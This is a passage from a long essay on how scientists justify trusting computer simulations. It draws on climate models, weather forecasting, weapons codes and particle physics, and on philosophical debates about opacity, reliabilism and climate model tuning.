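Some of the early successes also depended on errors that cancelled. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, which made them warm too quickly for a given forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, so their projected temperatures came out about right. A 2019 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the record should raise confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". Comparing warming relative to forcing supports this conclusion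 better than comparing temperatures alone, because it exposes this kind of cancellation.

The record is weaker evidence about much larger warming. The comparison relative to forcing assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, which is reasonable while forcing grows slowly and the deep ocean has hardly warmed. A model with high climate sensitivity and an ocean that absorbs heat quickly can produce much the same warming over a few decades as a model with low sensitivity and an ocean that absorbs heat more slowly, before the two diverge. RealClimate also acknowledges that climate sensitivity remains uncertain. The study tested only the global average temperature, so its results don't show that the models are adequate for predicting rainfall in a particular region.

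Extrapolating to larger warming is still different from the extrapolation on Columbia, because the laws of energy conservation and radiation will hold in a world 3 °C warmer, whereas the engineers had no comparable reason to think that Crater's formula held for large pieces of foam. The doubt is mainly about parameterisations. Katzav and Parker (2015), in *The future of climate modeling*, expect some of them to have limited use outside the circumstances in which modellers developed them. Modellers can test fast processes such as cloud formation by using the same model for weather forecasts, but only in today's climate. If clouds respond differently once the oceans are much warmer, the difference might not have shown up in the forecasts or in the past fifty years of warming.

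## How codes earned credit in weather forecasting, weapons work and particle physics

Comparing a model with observations tests it under one set of conditions. But modellers build most new models from techniques that others have used for decades. A technique's long record of success may be a reason to trust it where nobody can check the output.

### Credentials

Winsberg takes this idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote that experiments "have a life of their own". One of Hacking's examples was the microscope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) explains that people kept believing what they saw through microscopes even after Ernst Abbe pointed out that diffraction, the spreading of light around small objects, was important to how the instrument worked. They could inject fluid into a cell and watch the cell change shape as expected, and they could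 see the same structures with quite different kinds of microscope, so their trust did not depend on the old theory of the instrument.

Winsberg argues that a simulation technique gains credibility when its results fit accepted data, pencil-and-paper calculations and physical intuition, or when it leads to a successful prediction or piece of engineering. These techniques include numerical methods, rules of thumb about which effects to leave out, and ways of displaying results. The next model that uses a technique starts with some of the credibility it has gained, in addition to any support from theory.

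The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin listed strategies that experimenters use to show that a result is not an artefact of their apparatus. In *Franklin, Holmes, and the Epistemology of Computer Simulation*, Parker (2008) worked out simulation counterparts for the first five strategies below and thought the other four had counterparts too.

| Strategy | In an experiment | In a simulation |
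|---|---|---|
| Reproduce something known | A new spectrometer shows the familiar lines of hydrogen | A program matches an exact solution |
| Intervene and look for the expected effect | A stained cell changes colour under the microscope | Stronger simulated sunlight warms the simulated planet |
| Confirm with different apparatus | Optical and electron microscopes show the same dots in a cell | A different solution technique gives the same result |
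| Rely on a well-supported theory of the apparatus | Radio telescopes rest on the theory of radio waves | A weather code starts from the laws of fluid motion |
| Rule out errors and other explanations (the "Sherlock Holmes" strategy) | Astronomers attribute signals from Saturn's rings to electric discharges after excluding lightning, dust and faulty transmission | Modellers show that a simulated storm does not come from a bug, rounding or the grid |
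| Find an artefact that should be there | The spectrum of a solvent appears along with that of the sample | A coarse grid blurs a sharp front by the predicted amount |
| Argue from the result itself | Galileo's spots of light near Jupiter moved like a small planetary system | Simulated planets obey Kepler's laws, which nobody coded |
| Explain the result by an independent theory | The W boson has about the mass that theory predicted | A simulated hurricane is about as strong as a separate theory of heat engines allows |
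| Use statistics | A bump in the data is too large to be chance | An effect is much larger than the differences between repeated runs |

According to Parker, the Sherlock Holmes strategy of ruling out all plausible errors and alternative explanations justifies believing a result, while even several of the other strategies together may not. In practice, scientists can only rule out the errors they have thought of.

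Parker adds that past successes count only if they are relevant, meaning there is reason to think they indicate how well the program will do in the new case. Checks also raise confidence more when they are independent. Rerunning a program with shorter time steps raises confidence less than switching to a different solution technique, because the rerun is more likely to share an error with the original run.

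### Whether a technique can vouch for itself

Winsberg borrows Hacking's term "self-vindicating" for established techniques, though he prefers to say they carry their own credentials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that no method or instrument becomes trustworthy just by doing what it does. It also describes an argument by John Symons and Ramón Alvarado that trust in a method does not automatically pass to a device that uses it. Before people trust a mathematician, for example, they want evidence that he or she applies the rules of mathematics well, even though the rules themselves are sound.

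Winsberg can accept most of this, because the successes on his list are mainly checks against something outside the simulation. The exception is physical intuition, which modellers acquire partly by watching simulations. A technique may therefore seem right to them because it shaped their expectations.

Fields (2014) argues in *When Simulations Conflict* that Winsberg's principles of model-building cannot establish which result to believe when simulations disagree. For example, climate modelling centres use equally respected techniques but get different values of climate sensitivity. The techniques' credentials may support what the models have in common, but they don't show which value is right.

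A code's track record is therefore stronger evidence when there were many chances for a failure to show, and when those occasions resembled the new use. Weather forecasting, nuclear weapons work and particle physics differ greatly in both respects.

### Weather: a verdict every day

Numerical weather forecasting began with a failure. During the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson calculated by hand how the air pressure over part of Germany had changed during six hours on one day in 1910. He got a rise of 145 hectopascals, more than the usual difference between a deep storm and a strong high, but the real pressure had hardly changed. Small imbalances between the measured winds and pressures had produced huge false waves in the calculation.

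In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and von Neumann avoided this problem with an equation that leaves out such waves. It treats the atmosphere as a single layer in which each parcel of air keeps its total spin, including the spin it gets from the Earth's rotation. Their team solved the equation on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, using grid points about 700 kilometres apart. They made four 24-hour forecasts for days in early 1949, for which they already had weather maps to check the results against. One forecast was poor, but others captured the movement of large weather systems. Each took about 24 hours to compute, roughly as long as the period it covered.

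Success on selected days proved to be weak evidence that a model would forecast well in daily use. The group's later three-layer model reproduced the growth of a severe storm that struck the eastern United States in November 1950. But when the US government began issuing routine numerical forecasts in 1955, they were less accurate than the maps human forecasters drew. The forecasters went back to a one-layer model, and daily comparisons showed that its longest waves drifted west much too fast. In 1958 Paul Wolff corrected this by holding those waves still, while George Cressman added a term to the equation that slowed them down. A few test cases might not have revealed this error, but it was obvious when it recurred day after day.

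Forecast centres score their models by fixed rules. One common measure, the anomaly correlation, compares how far the forecast and the actual weather depart from what is normal for the place and season:

ACC = Σ(f × o) / √(Σf² × Σo²)

The anomaly correlation scores a forecast as Σfo / √(Σf² × Σo²), where f is the forecast departure from normal at a grid point, o is the actual departure, and Σ means adding up over all points. Suppose a model forecasts departures of +4, −2 and +1 degrees at three places, and the actual departures are +3, −3 and +2. The score is 20 / √(21 × 22), or about 0.93. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters often treat 0.6 as the lower limit of usefulness. Because the measure uses departures from normal, predicting that January will be colder than July does not raise the score. A forecast whose departures are all double the actual ones can still score 1, so forecasting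 centres also report the average size of the errors.

Weather centres usually score forecasts against an analysis, a map of the weather that combines observations with a short forecast from a model. The model therefore has some effect on its own score, especially where observations are sparse, so centres also compare forecasts directly with measurements from weather balloons and ground stations.

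In a 2015 review, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was about as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the anomaly correlation of five-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere rose from roughly 0.65 in the early 1980s to about 0.9 in the 2010s. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations, were much worse at first but caught up around 2000 as centres made better use of satellite data.

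So better models explain only part of the improvement. To separate the causes, centres also run one fixed version of a model on several decades of old observations. Its forecasts are more accurate for later years because the observations improved, but they improve less than the forecasts that centres issued at the time.

Weather centres change their models often, and a new version may not be as reliable as the old one. Before switching, they run the two side by side, often for months, and compare their scores. The same procedure works for a learned weather model.

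### Weapons: a useful falsehood and an archive of tests

Winsberg's main example of a technique with a history comes from the study of shock waves. In air, a strong shock is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and on any practical grid ordinary discretisation produces false oscillations around it. In 1950 von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer, who had both worked on such calculations at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, published a remedy called artificial viscosity. In a simple form, the program adds an extra pressure q wherever the fluid is being compressed:

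q = c² ρ (Δu)²

Here ρ is the density, Δu is the difference in velocity across a grid cell, and c is a number the programmer chooses. The extra pressure acts like strong friction and spreads the shock over a few cells. With cells a centimetre wide, the simulated shock is roughly 100,000 times too thick.

No real fluid behaves like this, but the method gives useful answers because conservation of mass, momentum and energy determines how conditions differ on the two sides of a steady shock, whatever its thickness. For example, if a shock moves through still air at twice the speed of sound, the pressure behind it is 4.5 times the pressure in front, and the density is about 2.7 times as high. A program that conserves mass, momentum and energy can get these ratios right even though it gets the inside of the shock wrong.

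Users of such methods can tell from the theory of fluids which part of the output to trust. Winsberg underrates the theory when he writes that it guided the methods but did not certify them. As with Arakawa's scheme, a conservation law gave users a reason for confidence before the methods had much of a track record.

Experience then revealed faults that the general argument had not. In 1987 the physicist William Noh analysed how artificial viscosity makes a layer of simulated gas too hot where a shock rebounds from a wall. By then Phillip Colella and Paul Woodward had developed the Piecewise Parabolic Method, which allows a jump between neighbouring cells and calculates the waves that spread from it. Astrophysicists have used it to simulate supernovae and supersonic jets. Winsberg describes it as a later stage of the technique that von Neumann and Richtmyer began. But its mathematics is very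 different, so their method's reputation alone could not justify trusting it. Woodward and Colella gave it its own credentials by comparing it with older methods on a common set of test problems.

Nuclear tests were the decisive check on weapons codes as a whole. The United States carried out more than a thousand between 1945 and September 1992, when it stopped testing. Designers adjusted their codes to fit the results, so the codes' record mainly supported predictions about weapons similar to those already tested.

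In 1993 Congress established a stockpile stewardship programme to maintain the weapons without nuclear tests. Laboratory scientists reanalyse archived test data, do experiments on materials and components, and run much more detailed simulations. The laboratory directors report every year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable. But materials age and manufacturers cannot always make replacement parts exactly as before, so the weapons slowly become less like the ones that were tested.

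In the early 2000s the laboratories adopted a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties. It applies to any engineered system that must stay above some threshold. Suppose a cooling pump must deliver at least 100 litres a minute and a simulation predicts 130, with an uncertainty of 20. The margin is 30, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 30 / 20 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 is supposed to indicate that the pump will work. If the engineers have missed an independent error of 30, however, the true uncertainty is √(20² + 30²), or about 36, and the ratio falls to 0.83.

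The ratio is therefore only as good as the estimate of uncertainty, which has been the focus of criticism. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the laboratories did not agree on how to define and calculate the quantities involved. A National Academies committee later judged the framework sound but asked the laboratories to explain their uncertainties more clearly. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed weapons designers, had already argued in 1995 that knowing when to believe a code depended on judgement the designers had acquired through testing. That judgement, they warned, could disappear as the designers retired. The physicist Richard Garwin favoured remanufacturing parts as closely as possible to their original specifications, which would keep the weapons near the tested cases and reduce reliance on new simulations.

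Simulations can fail in new conditions, as they did at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California that belongs to the stewardship programme. Based on simulations, scientists expected that by 2012 its lasers would make a capsule of fuel release more fusion energy than the laser light delivered. This did not happen until December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The failure is evidence against trusting codes far outside the conditions in which they earned that trust. It also shows the value of component experiments, because scientists discovered the problem in a laboratory and could improve both the design and the models.

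### Particle physics: checking next to the signal

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, study events they cannot see directly. A collision sends out hundreds of particles, and some background events look just like the process of interest, called the signal. To find how often the signal process happened, physicists count the events that look right, subtract the background, and correct for the signal events they missed:

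number produced = (events selected − background) / efficiency

To estimate how often a process happened, physicists subtract the expected background from the number of events they selected, then divide by the efficiency, which is the share of signal events that pass the selection. If they select 100 events, expect 60 from background, and have an efficiency of 0.4, they conclude that the process happened 100 times. If the background is really 70, the answer drops to 75. *Validation of the Simulation of Collision Events at the LHC* (Mättig, 2018) explains that both the background and the efficiency come from simulation, so an error in either directly changes the result.

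No single program can calculate a whole collision from the underlying theory. van Beekveld, Bothmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics*, put the practical limit for direct calculation at fewer than ten outgoing quarks and gluons, when hundreds are needed. Physicists instead connect several simulations, each of which passes its output to the next:

1. The first input describes how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. Theory cannot supply these shares, so physicists fit them to earlier measurements.
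2. A program calculates the most violent part of the collision, using the first few terms of an infinite series.
3. The outgoing quarks and gluons split repeatedly at random. Theory gives the probability of each split, but the program neglects some quantum effects that link them.
4. The quarks and gluons combine into particles called hadrons. Nobody can calculate this process in detail, so physicists use models with parameters that they fit to data.
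5. A detector simulation follows each particle through a virtual copy of the detector, choosing its interactions with the material at random, and converts the results into electronic signals.

Physicists process simulated signals with the same reconstruction software as real ones, as *Computational Particle Physics for Event Generators and Data Analysis* (2013) describes. They can then compare the two directly.

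Mättig argues that physicists can validate the whole chain by validating each step, because the steps are largely separate. For example, they have used real collisions to map where particles strike material inside the ATLAS detector, and compared the result with the simulated map. They also use the Z boson, whose mass earlier experiments measured to about two parts in 100,000. It can decay into two electrons, so physicists can check whether the energies of real and simulated electron pairs give the right mass. If they identify one electron with great confidence, they can also count how often the detector finds its partner, which measures the detector's efficiency without relying on the simulation.

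*Computational Particle Physics for Event Generators and Data Analysis* attributes confidence in detector simulations to thousands of validation measurements. But *Monte Carlo Simulation for Particle Detectors* (2012) notes that data for testing the underlying physics models are often missing or poor. Both can be true, since a detector simulation may be accurate for common particles and energies but poorly tested for rare ones. Models fitted to old data also don't always predict new data well. In 2010, the first ATLAS measurement of charged particles found 5 to 15% more in the central region than the simulations predicted, and physicists used the new data to adjust the models.

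Before claiming a discovery, physicists also test the background estimate in control regions. These are sets of real collisions that resemble the ones of interest but should contain almost no signal. Suppose a simulation predicts 500 background events in a control region and 50 in the signal region, but the detector records 600 in the control region. Physicists can scale up the estimate for the signal region:

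600 × 50 / 500 = 60

An error that affects both regions equally cancels out, so the simulation only has to get the ratio right. Physicists can test the ratio in another region between the two, and they often finish this work before looking at the signal region.

The search for the Higgs boson used several of these methods. In 2012 ATLAS found 13 events with four electrons or muons near the suspected mass of the Higgs, where it expected only about five from background. Physicists estimated the largest background from simulation and smaller ones using control regions. They also checked that the same data showed the known decay of single Z bosons into four such particles, at a mass far from the suspected signal.

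These checks can still miss a mistake. In 2011 physicists on the CDF experiment near Chicago reported an excess of events that looked like a new particle. Physicists on the nearby DØ experiment did not find it. By 2014 the CDF team had found that its simulation misrepresented the detector's response to sprays of particles from quarks and from gluons. After the team corrected this and improved its estimate of one source of background events, the excess disappeared.

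A control region works only if it contains no signal. In 2023 Elie Hammou and colleagues used artificial data to show that physicists could accidentally hide a new particle by fitting its effects into their description of the proton.

### What climate projection lacks

Long-range climate projection most obviously lacks the frequent outcomes that weather forecasting has. A weather centre that issues a five-day forecast every day gets 365 results a year to learn from. Climate modellers have to wait fifty years to check a fifty-year projection, and only one such period has passed since Phillips's experiment in 1956. They can score shorter projections sooner, but slow changes in the oceans and ice affect those less.

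Climate modeling also lacks an archive like that of the weapons laboratories, with many well-measured tests of the complete system. Ice ages and ancient warm periods are the nearest equivalent, but scientists have to infer both the temperatures and their causes from evidence such as ice, shells and sediment. The whole climate also has no control region like the millions of collisions without a signal that particle physicists can examine. Climate scientists have to simulate an Earth without the added greenhouse gases, so errors in the simulated natural variations affect their estimate of what people have changed.

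Climate modellers do have component tests and some credit from weather forecasting, since centres such as Britain's Met Office use versions of the same atmosphere model for both weather forecasts and climate projections. By Parker's standard of relevance, that credit applies much more to winds and storms than to clouds over a warmer ocean.

Volcanic eruptions also test climate models. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, Hansen's group predicted that the particles it put into the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth by about half a degree in 1992, which is roughly what happened. In 2002 Brian Soden and colleagues found that a climate model reproduced the cooling only if they let water vapour in the air fall with the temperature, which amplified the cooling. This supported the model's handling of one of the processes that determine climate sensitivity. But the cooling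 faded within a few years, so it provided little evidence about the slower processes.

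## Whether a process no one can follow can justify belief

The weather forecasters, weapons designers and particle physicists who built these track records could not follow their simulations step by step. Philosophers disagree about whether this undermines belief in the output and, if it doesn't, what supports that belief. Their answers are easiest to compare on a single case.

Suppose a program simulates how floods travel down a river. Engineers have checked it against 100 past floods, and in 99 of them it calculated the highest water level at a certain town to within 20 centimetres. Now a dam upstream may burst, and the program predicts that if it does, the water will stay just below the top of the town's flood wall. But the past floods were all caused by rain, and none was anything like a burst dam. Are the engineers justified in believing this prediction?

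### Essential opacity

Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to anyone whose own nature makes it impossible to learn every epistemically relevant element. A person may overcome ordinary opacity by studying the process, but not essential opacity, because no human could go through billions of calculations.

Durán and Formanek point out that there is no logical contradiction in a person checking every step of a climate model, so they take "impossible" to mean beyond anyone with a human lifespan and memory. They treat the relevant elements as the steps of an argument that leads to the output. Nobody has to check this argument down to the level of transistors. Someone who already knows how an adding circuit works can take its sums for granted and account for every step of a program that only prints a greeting. The flood program has far too many steps for anyone to do the same.

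Some philosophers doubt that human nature is what makes simulations opaque. In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Newman attributes their opacity to poor software engineering. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity is closely tied to how scientists build and use models. Better engineering can make code easier to read, but a climate simulation would still be too long to check by hand.

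Essential opacity seems to lead to a sceptical conclusion:

1. A person is justified in believing a result only if he or she can check every step that led to it.
2. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation.
3. So nobody is justified in believing the result of a large simulation.

The first premise is too strong. People cannot retrace how their brains turn light into the sight of a chair, yet they are justified in believing the chair is there. Grünke (2022) likewise concludes in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* that opacity is not in itself an obstacle to gaining knowledge from simulations. But anyone who rejects the premise still has to explain what justifies the belief.

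### Checking and understanding

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan who has checked every calculation in a simulation. She can be sure that the outcome follows from the model, but she may not see which earlier values made a later one large, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. Beisbart therefore defines opacity as difficulty in knowing and understanding why outcomes arise.

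Knowing why a simulation produced its result is the easier part. In one run of HadCM3, a British climate model, global sea level rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Nobody could explain this figure by tracing currents through the hardware or going through all the calculations, but a scientist can explain it in terms of the model. The simulated climate started in a certain state and changed according to certain equations, which the program solved well enough. Beisbart thinks scientists can often know all of this. For a climate model, the hardest of these claims to support is that the program solved the equations well enough, because the parameterisations may change with the grid.

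To understand why the sea rose by 0.44 metres, a scientist would also need to be able to work out how a different cloud formula would have changed the figure, or what change would have reduced it to 0.32. The scientist can find out by running the model again, but this is slow. Beisbart cites about four hours of processor time per simulated month for a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that rate, the 110 years would take about 220 days on one processor.

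Opacity therefore mainly prevents insight. It still affects justification indirectly, because scientists who can't tell what produced a result are less likely to notice that a bug produced it.

### Entitlement to rely on the output

The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that people may rely on their senses and on what others tell them without first collecting evidence that these sources are reliable. He calls this an entitlement, which a specific reason for doubt can cancel. Without entitlements, people would know very little, since most of the evidence they could collect would come from the same sources.

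Extended to simulations, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are entitled to rely on their senses and on testimony unless they have a reason for doubt.
2. They are also entitled to rely on computer proofs, because the computer merely passes on the justification that the mathematics already has. An example is the proof that four colours are enough for any map, for which a computer checked more than a thousand configurations.
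3. A simulation also carries out mathematics, using methods that experts have good reason to accept.
4. So scientists are entitled to rely on its output unless they have a reason for doubt.

Barberousse and Vorms (2014), in *About the warrants of computer-based empirical knowledge*, defend a version of this argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, justification passes along a chain from the experts, their methods and the underlying mathematics to the output. Beisbart has also compared relying on simulations to relying on the senses or on testimony.

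Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, deny that the mathematics behind a simulation is enough to justify its output. A computer proof needs no support from observation if the mathematics needs none. But a simulation's output also depends on tuned formulas, programming tricks and hardware, and only experience can show whether these work well. They add that scientists have reason to expect errors in complex simulations, so any entitlement to trust the output would often lapse anyway. Hatton found wide disagreement among the seismic software packages he compared, which supports this last point.

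Barberousse and Vorms could allow their chain to include links that depend on experience, but then someone has to test those links, and the entitlement no longer provides much of the justification. In any case, the entitlement does not help with the burst dam. People may trust their eyes by default, but not when they know that the light is strange. Likewise, the engineers are not entitled to trust the simulation by default, because they know that this flood is strange.

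### Trust in the modellers

Other philosophers, including Christoph Hubig and Andreas Kaminski, think that confidence in a simulation's result should depend on trust in the modellers' skill rather than in the simulation itself. Scientists can't inspect the whole process, but they can judge the people who built the program and interpret its output. Skilled modellers recognise implausible results and know what their programs are good for. Michael Resch and colleagues similarly emphasise modellers' artistry in interpreting simulations.

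This is a fair description of how many scientists behave. Weapons designers, for example, relied on judgement acquired through nuclear tests to decide when to trust a simulation code. But Symons and Alvarado object that this account does not explain how a scientist who trusts a simulation differs from a believer who trusts an oracle. The priests who interpreted the oracle at Delphi were also practised and respected, but they had no evidence that their method led to the truth. Symons and Alvarado think trust in simulations should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory, and that these also explain why it is sensible to trust modellers.

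The engineers in the example developed their skill on floods caused by rain. A colleague who has studied burst dams might have good grounds for accepting the program's answer, or might refuse to use the program at all. Either way, the town should listen because of what this colleague knows about burst dams, and a general reputation for skill would not be enough.

### Computational reliabilism

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. He later compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes a good cup, the next one is likely to be good too, which is not the case when a bad machine makes a good cup by luck.

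Durán and Formanek apply the idea to simulations and call the result computational reliabilism:

1. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process.
2. A simulation can be a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
3. Scientists can have good reasons to think that a simulation is reliable without following its steps.
4. So they can be justified in believing the output of an opaque simulation.

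The reasons can come from verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source by itself, but they give it a larger role in climate science, where scarce data make validation difficult.

Goldman did not require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want scientists to have reasons for trusting their checks. For instance, nobody should trust a simulation of segregation if a faulty random-number generator supplied the starting positions, so scientists need a reliable way to test the generator, then a reliable way to check that test, and so on. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it unclear whether the chain really differs from a chain of entitlements.

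This objection is not decisive, because every theory of justification has trouble explaining where reasons stop. In practice, it matters more where a particular chain of reasons leads. For the flood program, the chain soon reaches water gauges that people can read. A chain may also lead to other simulations, since established scientific knowledge now depends partly on them, as Durán and Formanek acknowledge. If it led only from one simulation to another, it would offer little support.

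*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends computational reliabilism to algorithms in general. It sorts the signs of an algorithm's reliability into three types, which concern its technical performance, its use of established scientific knowledge, and how well it stands up to debate and testing by the scientific community. Durán offers no rule for weighing them when they conflict.

Durán argues that an algorithm can be accurate without justifying belief in its results. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish people convicted of crimes or wanted for them from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Durán argues that this score does not justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because the network has no connection to established knowledge about crime.

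### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate is evidence about new cases only if the checked cases represent them. Symons and Horner's doubts about sampling errors in software are therefore a problem for computational reliabilism. In the example, the engineers checked only floods caused by rain, so the 99% success rate does not apply to floods caused by burst dams.

Durán's later version partly avoids this objection, because it treats reliability as more than a track record. Following the philosopher William Alston, Durán calls a process reliable if it would usually do well "over an appropriate range of cases". On this definition, the 99 successes are only evidence of reliability. But someone still has to decide whether the appropriate range includes burst dams.

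Humphreys raised a different objection, that some errors are serious enough to end trust in an algorithm, however rare they are. The town might reasonably ignore the flood program's one failure if it was off by 25 centimetres, but if it was off by 4 metres, the other 99 results are less reassuring. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* responds by proposing conditions designed to prevent such errors. That seems the right kind of response, but to prevent rare errors people generally need to know how they arise, and they can't learn that from a success rate.

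Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses. One of its software faults appeared only if the operator corrected the settings within about eight seconds, so it could go unnoticed until operators learned to type quickly. Many earlier treatments without an accident had not revealed it. Durán cites the machine as an example of inadequate testing, error messages and safety mechanisms.

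### Simulations as instruments

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that external signs of reliability can't be enough to judge whether a device people have built is reliable. We also need to know about its internal features, including where its errors come from. Alvarado thinks opacity is most harmful when someone is trying to find out how a device fails.

This objection belongs to a broader view that simulations are instruments. *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (Alvarado, 2022) presents this view as an alternative to treating them as models or experiments. A model can exist on paper, but a simulation has to run on a machine. Scientists can also simulate an entire experiment, so a simulation must differ from the experiment it represents. Alvarado compares simulations to microscopes and thermometers, which people design for a task, calibrate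 and gradually improve. A simulation that misrepresents its target is still a simulation, just as a broken thermometer is still a thermometer.

The comparison is useful because instruments have a working range. A mercury thermometer that has been right 99 times in a warm room still fails at −50 °C, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. Anyone who knows how the thermometer works can predict this failure without having seen it. But a thermometer touches what it measures, while the flood program has no contact with the future flood, so calibration alone can't guarantee that its output will match the real flood.

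Durán also discusses the microscope, and says it is reliable partly because the laws of optics guided its construction. Those laws explain how the instrument works inside, so the disagreement is smaller than the labels "internal" and "external" suggest. Both philosophers can accept that scientists need some knowledge of what is in a program, and neither requires them to follow every calculation.

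### Which cases count

Suppose the flood program leaves out the water's inertia. This is a common simplification, and it works well when a river rises slowly, because the pull of gravity down the slope then nearly balances friction. It works badly for the sudden wave from a burst dam. The engineers can now sort the same 100 checks by how fast the water rose:

| Kind of flood | Checked | Correct | Success rate |
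|---|---|---|---|
| All floods | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| Rose by less than 1 metre an hour | 95 | 95 | 100% |
| Rose by 1 metre an hour or more | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Burst dam | 0 | 0 | none |

A burst dam can be classed as a flood, a fast flood or a burst dam, and the program's success rate for it could be 99%, 80% or unknown, depending on which class we use. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch quotes Timothy Williamson's version, which is about how similar other cases must be to count towards reliability.

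All these views give different answers about the dam depending on which group of cases, or reference class, the engineers put the flood in. If they count it as just another flood, the program is reliable, they have no special reason to doubt it, their experience is relevant, and they are using the instrument within its range. None of this holds if they count it as a dam burst. Counting successes can't settle which group is right, because the engineers have to choose a group before they can count. A very broad group hides differences that matter, while a group containing only this flood has a success rate of either 0 or 100%, and the engineers can't know which before the dam bursts.

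A sensible group contains cases that are alike in whatever affects the program's error. In this case the error depends on the speed of the rise, which the engineers know because they know what the program leaves out. They can know this without following a single run, since it concerns the model rather than the arithmetic. On this evidence, they are not justified in telling the town that the wall will hold.

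Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one setting and not in another. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, and describes it as successful in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgement. This disagreement doesn't mean Watson was wrong, but its success rate in American hospitals was clearly a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

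For a climate model, it is harder to tell which cases belong together. Because of the doubt about clouds, nobody can be sure whether a projection of 3 °C of warming is more like the successful past projections or the burst dam.

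## Tuning, and what a tuned match is worth

Climate models reproduce the warming of the past century fairly well. However, modellers tune uncertain parameters to observations, and they already know how much the Earth has warmed. If they tuned a model to past warming, its match with that warming may give little reason to think the model is right or to trust its projections for the next century.

### Why climate models need tuning

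Averaged over the globe and the year, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth reflects roughly 100 watts, absorbs the other 240, and emits nearly all of that to space as heat. A simulated Earth that absorbs slightly more than it emits will warm until the two balance. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, estimate that an error of 1 watt per square metre typically shifts the simulated global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 K. An error equal to 0.3% of the incoming sunlight can therefore shift the simulated temperature by as much as all the warming since the start of the industrial era, which was about 1 K when they wrote.

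Nobody can calculate the effect of clouds that precisely. On balance, clouds cool the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre, give or take several watts. Modellers therefore mostly tune the cloud formulas. They often adjust the speed at which ice crystals fall. When the crystals fall faster, there are fewer ice clouds, so the simulated Earth absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat. Modellers look for a speed at which both flows are close to 240 watts per square metre. They also adjust how readily droplets turn into rain, how much clouds mix with the air around them, and how much sunlight snow and sea ice reflect.

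Some climate modeling groups first adjust a formula in a single simulated column of air. Most tune the whole atmosphere model with sea temperatures fixed to observed values, then connect it to an ocean model and check that the simulated climate stays close to the real one.

Some modellers avoid calling tuning "calibration" because a parameter may compensate for a fault elsewhere in the model. If they later correct that fault, the output can get worse, because the compensation remains. But tuning can also expose a fault. If a formula works only with an implausible parameter value, or needs different values in different regions, the formula is probably wrong.

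### Who tunes to past warming

In 2014 Hourdin's group surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 said they adjusted parameters to get properties such as the energy balance right. They disagreed about tuning to twentieth-century warming, which 35% considered a very important or decisive target and 30% would not consider at all during development. Some modellers want to keep the temperature record as an independent test, while others think it is too valuable an observation to leave out of tuning.

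A centre that doesn't explicitly tune its model to past warming may still be influenced by it. Modellers can stop changing a sensitive parameter once the simulated warming looks right, or leave out a poorly understood process because the model seems to do well without it. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) acknowledge in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* that their own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, made such choices before it explicitly tuned to the warming record.

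In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found indirect evidence of such influence. Among the climate models he compared, those with higher climate sensitivity tended to have weaker forcing, so their simulated past warming differed less than one would expect. The pattern was less clear in the fifth phase of CMIP. RealClimate disputed a claim that modellers had calibrated nearly every model precisely to the record, pointing out that that phase's models simulated between 0.25 and 1.17 °C of warming over the twentieth century. With a range that wide, not every centre can have tuned precisely, but some may have tuned loosely.

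### A climate sensitivity of 7 K

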